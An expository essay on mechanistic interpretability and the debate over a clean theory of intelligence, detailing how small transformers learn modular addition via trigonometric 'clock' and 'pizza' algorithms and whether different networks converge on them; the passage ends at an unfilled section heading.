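# Clean algorithms found inside trained neural networks, and what they show about a theory of intelligence

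## The dispute over a theory of intelligence, and the terms needed to follow it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. Engineers choose the overall design, and an automatic procedure then adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to reach its answers, so researchers who want to know it have to examine the network's internals. This work is called mechanistic interpretability.

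Some of the algorithms found inside trained networks are surprisingly tidy. Researchers found that a small network trained to add whole numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock, treats each number as an angle and adds the angles with sines and cosines. The method would take up a line or two of a trigonometry textbook, and nobody had programmed it into the network. By contrast, language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of adjustable numbers. People have found recognisable mechanisms in them, but nobody can summarise a whole model.

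The contrast bears on the older question of whether there is a clean theory of intelligence, meaning a short, precise framework that describes intelligence in general, as mechanics describes motion. If networks keep learning short, exact procedures on their own, that seems to be evidence for such a theory, but it might only show that particular tasks, such as addition, have short, exact solutions.

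### Momentum or fitness

Among AI safety researchers, the argument took its current form in September 2018, when the AI researcher Richard Ngo published an essay called "Realism about rationality". He compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact equation, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Fitness is indispensable to biology, but biologists can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. A full account would have to describe more or less the whole organism, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo used "realism about rationality" to mean the mindset that intelligence is more like momentum than fitness.

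He was sceptical of it, mainly because human and animal intelligence is messy, as are human concepts and neural networks, the closest replica of intelligence anyone had built. (In 2018 the claim that neural networks are messy was close to an assumption, since few people had read an algorithm out of a trained network.) He granted that human intelligence copes with many domains it never evolved for, which is evidence for realism. But an animal can also do well in a new habitat, and that doesn't require a formula for fitness.

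One candidate for a clean theory already existed. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised in the early 2000s, is an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Shane Legg and Hutter later defined the intelligence of an agent π in the same spirit:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

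Here μ runs over a set of environments, V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and w(μ) is the weight of that environment in the total. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) treats this work as a model case of the belief in one universal intelligence. Ngo refused to count it as a simple yet powerful description of intelligence, just as he would not call physics such a description of biology. Particle physics applies to kidneys in principle, but it doesn't teach a doctor how they work. Similarly, AIXI needs unlimited computation, and the formula does not explain how an agent with limited computation can act well.

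The essay prompted a long argument in its comments, where the most developed reply challenged its treatment of biology. Fitness, the expected number of an organism's descendants, is a mathematical quantity, and population genetics has exact results about it. Another commenter cited the Price equation. Under this equation, if offspring inherit a trait faithfully, the change in the trait's average over one generation equals the covariance of trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. Biology therefore has an exact theory of a messy subject, and the mess is confined to measuring inputs such as fitness.

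Ngo answered that intelligence is just as easy to define, as expected performance on a broad range of tasks, but that this definition would provide a way to measure intelligence without a model of how it works. He said mathematical models of evolution are true but don't help anyone build a better bird. His critic replied that the models might help someone build a better evolution, and that birds need their own mathematics, which will be messier.

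The same critic argued that a theory can't be simpler than the specification of its subject. Nobody expects a short equation for the coastline of Africa, one arbitrary continent among all those on all planets, but there is fairly compact physics about what coastlines are possible. On this account, a particular brain or network is like Africa, and the clean theory would cover the whole space of possible minds. If this is right, a mess inside one network is poor evidence against a clean theory, and a tidy mechanism inside one network is not obviously strong evidence for it.

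Computational learning theory is the branch of mathematics that proves how well a learner will do on new cases, given the examples it has had. Ngo accepted it as evidence for realism but said that, to his knowledge, it had played no important part in the success of deep learning, the training of many-layered networks. His critic replied that it plays a minor part, because some deep-learning methods, such as deep Q-learning (a way of learning from reward), are adaptations of older algorithms that come with proofs.

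A third commenter objected that better algorithms can be longer. The schoolbook way to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps and a few lines of code. Methods that take about n^2.8 steps are more complicated, and methods near n^2.4 are far more complicated. This objection applies most directly to trained networks, because training selects for performance. The commenter added that machine learning can produce an algorithm that performs well but has a long description and is hard to prove anything about. Ngo's critic attributed the poor understanding of deep learning to the field's youth, and pointed out that people built engines before they had thermodynamics.

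One reply in favor of a theory accepted that intelligence is more like fitness than momentum, but saw no reason for pessimism, since biologists would surely want a theory of evolution. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, says that people disagree even about what the disagreement is. It also records the crux proposed by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, which is whether any theory of rationality will be precise enough to build hierarchies of abstraction on, as programmers build languages on top of logic gates. This is a good reason to ask that a clean theory be precise as well as short, since a slogan about intelligence would be easy to write but impossible to build on.

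By 2020 Ngo thought that a follow-up comment of his summarised his point better than the essay had. In it he split the claim into two hypotheses, one about how lawlike the best description of the workings of intelligence will turn out to be, and one about whether intelligence stays well defined in the limit, as "perfect rationality". He doubted the second in particular, much as someone might doubt that "perfect fitness" means anything and still find plenty of regularity in how animals work. Interpretability examines existing systems, so it can provide evidence about the first hypothesis but little about the second.

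In a comment under Alex_Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), a post defending mathematical research into what agents are, Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now endorses something very close to what he had called rationality realism. He cites no finding about networks, so the comment is not itself evidence. In a much longer comment under the same post, an anonymous commenter argued the sceptical side, saying that people remember the elegant mathematics that later turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that never did. The commenter accepted that the theory of computation is compact and correct, but thought it may be a nearly unique case. Another commenter replied that most experiments come to nothing too, and that a few successes of pure thought, including Turing's, account for a large share of scientific progress.

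### Simple methods, complicated contents

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), drew two conclusions from seventy years of AI research, and they support opposite sides of the dispute.

Sutton's better-known conclusion is that simple general methods win. Researchers like to build their own knowledge into a system, which helps for a while, but then a method that uses more computation overtakes it. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of people who had been encoding an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In Sutton's view, search and learning are the two techniques that seem to scale without limit.

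His other conclusion is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argues that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries, because these belong to an outside world whose complexity is endless. He says designers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity.

Sutton's examples are contests between systems, which test the claim about methods but provide much less evidence about contents. In chess and speech recognition, the simple content that humans had chosen lost, which could have happened because no simple content exists or because the humans guessed wrong. Interpretability can separate these explanations, because a trained network is the product of the kind of method Sutton recommends, and a researcher who examines one can see what it learned without humans choosing the content. The clock-adding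 network is already a small exception to his rule, since rotation of a circle is a symmetry and the network handles it in a simple way.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, asked whether there is a simple algorithm for intelligence in the *Appendix* to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, his online textbook. He tried to quantify the human brain's complexity in two ways, from its wiring and from its genes. A wiring diagram would have to cover about 100 trillion connections, which comes to roughly 70 quadrillion bits at ten numbers per connection. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million positions, each worth two bits. If half of the difference concerns the brain, then 125 million bits separate a human brain from a chimpanzee's. This is about 25 million words of English, and smaller than the wiring diagram by a factor of around half a billion.

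Chimpanzees think too, so the comparison is not a fair measure of what genes contribute. But even the complete human genome, at three billion positions, holds only about six billion bits, which is still too few to specify the brain's wiring by a factor of more than ten million. The genome has to specify something more like a way of growing and learning, and experience supplies a good deal of the rest.

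Nielsen found the other evidence inconclusive. In an experiment from 2000, Mriganka Sur's team rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, which then developed a rough version of the structures found in visual cortex. This suggests that different regions share some principles of learning, though the tests of the ferrets' sight were crude. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, by contrast took the brain's hundreds of specialised regions as a sign that intelligence comes from diversity: "The trick is that there is no trick." Nielsen replied that the regions could still have grown from common principles. He did not expect anyone to find a thousand-line program for intelligence, but he thought researchers would learn more by acting as though one existed.

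A good deal of this argument runs together three things that could each be simple or not:

- The procedure that trains a network. For a language model this is already short. A competent programmer can write the core of it in some hundreds of lines, leaving out the text that the model trains on.
- What the trained network contains. This is the subject of Sutton's second claim, and the thing that interpretability examines.
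- A theory that covers all capable systems, including ones that nobody has built. This is the clean theory of intelligence.

A learner can be complicated even if its learning procedure, or the theory that describes it, is simple. A short procedure applied to trillions of words can produce contents as intricate as the words. A clean theory might describe what all good learners have in common but leave nearly everything about any particular learner unexplained.

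### What there is to look at inside a network

The adjustable numbers in a network are called its weights. A neuron, the network's simplest working part, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

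Current language models use a design called the transformer. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each position in the text keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones.

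Attention heads and neurons do the computing. An attention head moves information between positions. It scores the earlier positions for relevance to the current one and copies over a blend of information from them, weighted by those scores. The neurons then work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

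A circuit is a subset of these parts, together with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. Suppose someone suspects that a model tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural and uses this to choose between "is" and "are". They could start with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and predicts "plural" if the total is above some threshold. If the trained probe predicts well on new sentences, this information can be read from the residual stream, but the model may not use it.

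So the next step is to interfere with the network. In an ablation, the researcher removes or neutralises a part, say by replacing one attention head's output with its average over many sentences, and checks whether the model gets worse at choosing the verb. Ablations can mislead, because another part sometimes compensates, and because a damaged network may fail for reasons unrelated to what the part normally does. An intervention is more specific. The researcher edits the internal activity to represent a plural subject where the sentence has a singular one, and leaves everything else unchanged. If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", there is good reason to think this representation causes the output.

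### What "compact" means

Description length is a better measure of how compact a mechanism is than how elegant somebody finds it. It is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to list the rule's errors.

A table that gives the last two digits of the sum of any two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. Each entry has 100 possible values, so it takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, and the whole table takes about 66,000 bits. The instruction "add the two numbers and keep the last two digits" takes under 400 bits (48 characters at 8 bits each) and can replace the table for a reader who knows how to add.

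Suppose that 100 entries break the rule. Each exception takes about 13 bits to locate and 6.6 to correct, so the rule and its exceptions take around 2,400 bits, still a small fraction of the table's length. If exceptions are listed this way, the rule stops shortening the description when about a third of the entries violate it. If somebody had filled the table at random, there would almost certainly be no rule to find, and no description would be much shorter than the table itself.

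The same accounting works for networks. If a model has 70 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, the list of its weights is a complete description about 1.1 trillion bits long. A mechanism is compact if a much shorter statement predicts what the network does, with few errors left to list. "It adds correctly" may describe a network's answers perfectly without explaining how the network gets them, so claims about mechanisms also have to predict the internal activity, including what happens under ablation and intervention.

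Finding a short description proves that one exists, but failing to find one proves very little, because provably no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object. A network that looks like a mess may have no short description, or it may have one that nobody has found yet.

### Three views, and what each would lead one to expect

People in this dispute tend to fit results to the view they started with, so it helps to decide in advance which results would support which view. Oldenburg and colleagues describe how some researchers read scaling laws (the smooth improvement of models with size) as convergence on a universal intelligence, while others read the same laws as separate gains on particular benchmarks. Their biological example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping a running total of distances and directions. A realist holds that ants and humans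 have different approximate solutions to one abstract problem of navigation. A pluralist replies that the single problem exists only in the analyst's description, and that each animal faces a different problem in its own surroundings.

On the rediscovery view, trained networks converge on compact principles that a theory of intelligence could state. If so, networks with different designs and starting points should arrive at the same procedures. Some of those procedures should be general, such as ways of learning from examples or weighing evidence, and should still explain a good share of the behaviour as networks get more capable. Supporters can accept that a language model needs a lot of room to store facts, since no short rule generates the world's capital cities, but they would expect the mechanisms that use those facts to have a short description.

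On the compact-pieces view, some parts of a network have short descriptions but the whole does not. Researchers would keep finding real circuits, exact enough to survive intervention, but together these would not explain the whole network. Much of the remainder might be heuristics, simple local rules that each work in some cases. A mechanism that just adds together the outputs of many heuristics, with no single procedure behind them, is a bag of heuristics, and its description grows with every heuristic in it. On this view, short descriptions should cover a smaller share of a network as its range widens.

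On the task-structure view, the mechanisms are compact because the task has a compact solution. Clock addition has a short exact solution, so a network that masters it under pressure to be economical will probably contain something short and exact, whether or not intelligence has a theory. Compact mechanisms should then appear where the task has a compact solution and nowhere else, and changing the task should change the mechanism. Agreement between networks would be unsurprising, since a simple task may have few good solutions, so it does little to distinguish task structure from rediscovery.

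Those two are harder to tell apart when the task is itself general. Updating a belief on new evidence, for example, has an exact solution in probability theory, Bayes' rule. If a network trained only to predict turned out to contain a compact version of this rule, someone who holds the task-structure view could fairly say that the compactness again came from the task, but the task would be a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

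## Modular addition: a network whose algorithm has been read in full

Modular addition works like the clock addition described earlier, with any whole number p, called the modulus, in place of 12. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and if a total is p or more, we subtract p. The task fits in a table of p² sums, which a network with enough weights could store. Researchers therefore train the network on part of the table and test it on the rest. To do well on the test, the network must learn a rule rather than just memorise the sums it was trained on.

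### The task and the grokking curve

Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind, including addition, subtraction and division modulo 97. They gave each number its own arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3, or that the symbols were numbers at all, so the network could learn about a symbol only from the equations it appeared in. Power and colleagues compare this to solving a Sudoku.

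Their best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all of its training examples right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to a perfect score only after nearly a million. They used the name "grokking" for this delayed jump from memorising the training examples to answering unseen ones correctly.

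The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. On another of their tasks, combining permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50% when the network had only about a quarter of the table. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula to 384 configurations of small networks doing modular arithmetic. Under this formula, doubling the data makes the jump come about four times sooner, while doubling the network's width makes it come only about 1.2 times sooner.

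Power and colleagues also plotted the vectors that a successful network had learned for the numbers in modular addition. The numbers lay around a loop, and repeatedly adding 8 traced a path along it, which hinted at what the successful networks had learned.

### The algorithm, step by step

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network does with its circles. Their main network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It read a, b and an equals sign, and gave its answer at the equals sign. The modulus was 113, so the table had 12,769 entries, and they trained the network on 30% of them. Training accuracy soon reached 100%. Accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then rose to nearly 100%.

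They claim that the network computes the answer in three steps:

1. It turns each input number into an angle. At frequency k, the angle for a is 2πka/113, and the network represents it by its cosine and sine. It does this for a handful of different frequencies.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two inputs to get the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. They use the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
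3. For every possible answer c, the output weights apply the same kind of identity once more to get the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. They then add up these cosines over the frequencies.

The score for answer c is therefore

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the sum runs over the frequencies k that the network uses. (The real network gives each cosine its own coefficient.) A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. If p is prime, that happens only when c equals a + b, or differs from it by a multiple of p. The wrap-around needs no separate step, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started.

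For example, with p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8, so the right answer is 8 mod 7 = 1. At k = 1 each unit is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees, which puts 3 at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. Their cosines are −0.90 and −0.22, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1. The scores for all seven possible answers are as follows:

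| Answer c | k = 1 only | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but its neighbours are close behind at 0.62. The size of the lead matters because training rewards confidence as well as correctness. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so the right answer's probability depends on its lead over the others. If the network used the scores in the table unchanged, the right answer would get a probability of 31% with one frequency, 59% with two and 85% with all three.

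With a modulus of 113, a single frequency does much worse. At k = 1, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, and the network would have to multiply its scores by nearly 1,500 to make the right answer ten times as probable as either of them. Any other single frequency has the same problem with different wrong answers. At k = 14, the answers 8 away from the right one score 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of 113.

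A second frequency can separate answers that the first one confuses. Answers 8 away from the right one score −0.990 at k = 35, which cancels their high score at k = 14. Answers 16 away score high at both frequencies, with 0.994 at k = 14 and 0.961 at k = 35, but they score about −0.65 at k = 52. Nanda and colleagues found that their main network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores above 2.6, which is already a comfortable gap. Using all 56 distinct frequencies would lower every wrong answer's score to −0.5, as in the last column of the table.

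### The evidence that the network works this way

Correct answers alone can't show that the network uses this formula, so Nanda and colleagues looked for evidence inside it.

The analysis began with the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and a list with no particular pattern generally needs all the frequencies. The network's input weights contained substantial waves at only six of the 56 frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of those. Ten vectors, a cosine and a sine for each of these five key frequencies, were almost enough to describe the output weights, which could have required many more. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the whole.

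They then checked whether the neurons' activity fitted the trigonometry. The output weights use ten directions in that activity, and the formula predicts a multiple of the cosine or sine of the angle for a + b along each one. That single term accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variance. Most neurons also specialised in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of that frequency explained over 85% of the variance. A weighted total of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the final scores, across all 113 possible answers to all 12,769 sums.

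They also replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the effect. The loss in the table below is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. Guessing uniformly among the 113 possible answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 0.00000025 |
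| Replace the scores with the fitted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. So the network needs the parts that the formula describes and seems to need nothing else. The improvements in the table are less impressive than they look, because the loss was already close to zero and the accuracy close to perfect. They still suggest that the unexplained 5% of the scores is mostly noise. If it were a second method that helped the network add, deleting it should have made the network worse.

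The formula requires the network to multiply sines and cosines, which a neuron can't do directly. Two of the four attention heads do some of the multiplying, because a head multiplies what it copies by a relevance score. The other two mostly strengthen the input signal. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a simpler network without attention, each neuron gives only a noisy signal about the sum, and that the errors cancel in a kind of majority vote because the neurons' waves start at evenly spread points.

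Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks, trained from different random starting weights. All four used the same method with three or four key frequencies each, though the frequencies differed from run to run. With the key frequencies removed, all four did worse than guessing. Networks with two layers or with other moduli also used versions of the algorithm. The fit was weaker in a few cases. A sum of cosines explained only 71 to 74% of the variance in the scores of networks trained with light dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and 64% in one network that was trained on 80% of the table and used just two frequencies.

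A stricter test is to replace the network with the formula and check the results. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) fitted a trigonometric function to the scores of two networks trained on addition modulo 31, both again simpler in design than the transformer. In both cases, the fitted function alone gave the right answer for every pair held back from training.

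By a rough calculation, the algorithm takes far fewer bits to write down than the network's weights. The main network has about 226,000 weights, which take some 7 million bits at 32 bits each. The formula, its five frequencies and their coefficients fit in a few hundred characters, or a few thousand bits, and they predict the network's answers without a list of errors. Predicting its internal activity takes more bits. Each of the 433 specialised neurons needs its own frequency and around a dozen coefficients, which adds up to between 100,000 and 200,000 bits, and the remaining 79 neurons need longer descriptions. The total is still far shorter than the list of weights, but most of it records how one particular network happens to spread the algorithm over its neurons. By altering the training rule, Sager and colleagues got the same computation out of the equivalent of 154 neurons or of 254.

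### What happens during the delay

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that track a developing mechanism before it shows in the network's accuracy.

The restricted loss is the network's loss when everything except the key frequencies is deleted from its scores. It falls as the trigonometric circuit starts to work. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples only, when the key frequencies are deleted instead. It should be high if the network relies on the trigonometric circuit, but deleting those frequencies should make little difference if the network has memorised the examples, since a memorised table is spread over all the frequencies.

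These measures split the training of the main network into three phases. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised. The excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, and the key frequencies contributed nothing useful. The circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. Accuracy on the training and test pairs barely changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was gradually moving from memorised answers to computed ones. The last phase, called cleanup, ran from epoch 9,400 to epoch 14,000. The network lost its memorised answers, apparently because of weight decay, the training penalty on large weights. Test accuracy rose suddenly in this phase, when the circuit was already in place and the memorised answers stopped interfering with it.

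This is good evidence against reading the jump as the moment of discovery. However, the researchers had to know the finished network's key frequencies before they could measure anything. They mention a version that tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest effect, but it still presupposes the Fourier algorithm. They also say that they can't predict when the jump will come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, researchers usually derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and apply them to earlier checkpoints afterwards. The review says these measures have been demonstrated most completely in the controlled setting of grokking.

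The delay and the algorithm can each occur without the other, although the literature usually discusses them together. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on at least 60% of the table, the networks generalised at once, with no grokking, and still learned the Fourier algorithm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, where nobody has extracted a comparable formula. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, even found it in linear regression, which has no circuits to form. A delayed jump in accuracy is therefore not a sign that a model has learned a compact algorithm.

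### Traces of the algorithm in networks that fail

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, March 2026) traced the beginnings of the algorithm to an even earlier point, in a simpler network. The network had a single layer of 256 neurons, without attention, and learned addition modulo 97. As in the earlier experiment, it trained on 30% of the table. In some runs Swaroop corrupted up to 30% of the training answers. A network can memorise wrong answers as easily as right ones, and with 30% of them wrong it never learned to add. At the end of training it got 0.40% of the unseen pairs right, compared with about 1% for guessing.

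Each neuron in such a network has one set of weights for a, one for b and one for the possible answers. After successful training on clean data, each set looks like a wave. The waves for a and b are nearly square, flipping between a high value and a low one, whereas those in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues were smooth sines and cosines. A neuron's three waves share a frequency, and the phase of the output wave (the point at which it peaks) equals the sum of the two input phases. This is another form of adding angles. The neuron responds most strongly when the angle of a is near the phase of the a wave and the angle of b is near the phase of the b wave. The angle of a + b is then near the sum of the two phases, and the neuron raises the scores of answers whose angle is near that sum.

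To look for this pattern in the networks that had failed, Swaroop read one frequency and three phases off each neuron, discarded everything else, and built a new network out of perfect waves of equal height. The new networks built from those that had scored 0.40% scored 95.8% on average over 15 runs. When Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights, the result scored about 1%, so the information must have come from the trained networks.

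This headline result concerns networks that finished training without ever generalising, so another of Swaroop's results bears more directly on what exists before grokking. Swaroop trained networks on clean data and saved a copy of each when its training accuracy first reached 99%. These copies got essentially none of the unseen pairs right, but their idealised versions got 85.2% right. The figure dropped to 55% when Swaroop kept the wave heights and offsets the network had learned so far instead of idealising them. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there.

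"Already there" may be too strong for the early copies. None of their neurons met Swaroop's own criterion for a wave. A neuron had to score above 7.5 on the wave-detection measure to count as structured, and the early neurons averaged 2.6, within the range of 2 to 3 that random numbers get. In about 16% of the neurons, the three sets of weights already agreed on their strongest frequency, far more often than chance would produce, but in most neurons they did not.

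The rebuilding procedure also contributes much of the rebuilt networks' accuracy. Swaroop built networks of the same size from scratch, with random input phases and evenly spread frequencies, and set each output phase to the sum of the input phases. These networks scored 98.5%. The trained weights therefore need to provide little beyond a rough tendency to obey the phase rule, and the experimenter, who knows the algorithm in advance, provides the rest. The procedure also depends on having the right template. Networks with a different neuron function, tanh, learned to add with 99.6% accuracy, but the versions rebuilt from them did no better than guessing, apparently because their phases obey the rule only up to a half turn.

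It seems safer to conclude that the ingredients of the algorithm are present early, but too weakly for the network to use. This fits the gradual formation that Nanda and colleagues measured. Their restricted loss showed nothing useful at the key frequencies during memorisation, but it measures what the network can do with its scores as they are, while Swaroop tests what an informed outsider could reconstruct from the weights. Swaroop also notes that the experiments cover only one task and one kind of network.

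### What one fully read network can establish

The modular addition network shows that training can produce an exact algorithm that nobody specified. Researchers chose the network's design, the penalty on large weights and the share of the addition table to train on, but they gave it no trigonometry or information about the order of the numbers. This weakens Ngo's argument from the messiness of neural networks, because some networks look messy only until somebody finds the right description.

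Earlier work had found that networks trained on multiplication with the same modulus used all the frequencies at once, which suggested a different and less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that result to the choice of Fourier transform, since the usual one suits addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of a single base, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, the base can be 3. Then 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5, the same as 12 modulo 7. With a transform suited to exponents, the trained network's weights became sparse again, and the algorithm turned out to be addition on a circle of exponents.

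However, a network may not find a short solution to a task even when one exists. Power and colleagues also tried the rule x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which is short and as exact as addition. Their networks did not generalise within the training time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table, and in effect only memorised the examples. Longer training or a different network might have changed that. Still, the result complicates the simplest form of the task-structure view, because the network must also be able to build the solution from its components and reach it by training. Rotation suits a transformer because its attention heads can multiply and its weights can represent circles.

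This case is weak evidence about intelligence in general, however complete the reverse engineering is. The table has 12,769 entries, all correct, and one rule covers every entry. Few things that people or language models do are like this. Addition on a circle also looks the same from every starting point, and Fourier analysis is the standard mathematics for that kind of symmetry, so the result fits the task-structure view and the rediscovery view equally well.

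It is also unclear how far the method extends. Nanda and colleagues point out that a single circuit solves their task, while larger models use more circuits, and larger ones, for much harder tasks. Their analysis took a lot of manual work, and both progress measures apply only to small networks on this one problem.

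## Whether different networks find the same algorithm

The rediscovery view implies that independently trained networks should find the same algorithm. Nanda et al. found the same method in five transformers, but all five had the same design and were trained on the same task, and they still used different frequencies. He et al. attribute such differences to chance. In a simpler network, each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the frequency that starts strongest and best aligned outgrows the others during training.

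The universality hypothesis, in its usual form, is that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 in *Zoom In*, an early essay on circuits. If it holds, analyzing one network also teaches us about many others. But people have often left "similar" undefined, and much of the later disagreement is about what the word means.

### Two ways to add on a circle

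Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and reported that small changes in design can lead to different algorithms. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had frozen so that each head always gave both inputs the same weight. Both networks placed the numbers on circles but combined the two inputs differently.

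According to Zhong and colleagues, the standard transformer used the clock, their name for the trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues had found. It multiplies sines and cosines to reach the point on the circle at the angle for a + b. Frozen attention can't multiply, and the network with frozen attention used a method they call the pizza. It averages the points for a and b, which gives the midpoint of the line between them, inside the circle.

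A clock face shows why the midpoint is useful. The numbers 10 and 3 sit at 300 and 90 degrees, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 15 degrees from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock, the correct sum. On a clock, 4 + 9 is also 1, and its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. Doubling that gives 390 degrees, which is the same as 30. All the pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the region around each such line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices.

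The network doesn't need multiplication to do the doubling. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| stays within about 0.17 of cos 2t, and two neurons that turn negative sums into zero can produce an absolute value between them. At frequency k, the score for answer c comes out as approximately

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which makes some sums harder than others. On the clock face, this distance is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but 0.26 for 10 + 3. It is zero for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, because the numbers in each pair lie opposite each other and their midpoint falls on the centre, although the two sums have different answers. A network can get round this by using several circles at different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.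 The pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with its three main circles.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to define a measure called distance irrelevance. They take the score that a network gives to the right answer for each sum and group the sums by the difference a − b. They then divide the average spread of scores within a group by the spread over all sums. The result is near 0 if the difference largely determines the score, as it does in the pizza algorithm, and closer to 1 if the difference doesn't matter. It was 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network.

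They also trained networks with attention partly frozen, and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock, and some networks seemed to run both algorithms in parallel.

A less famous result in the same work fits the rediscovery view less well. Of the one-layer transformers that learned to add perfectly, only 34% placed the numbers on clean circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or in looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their threshold for a clean circle was strict, so some of the rest may have narrowly missed it. Still, the tidy algorithms came from a selected minority of successful networks, even on a task as simple as addition.

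Sager and colleagues found much more agreement between networks when they kept the design fixed and varied the training rule. Every rule that led to delayed generalisation on modular addition produced the Fourier algorithm, and none produced the pizza algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm still varied widely in how many neurons they used for it. Those that spread it over nearly all their neurons were more robust to random deletion of neurons, while those that concentrated it in fewer neurons learned subtraction about twice as fast afterwards.

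### Shuffling five objects

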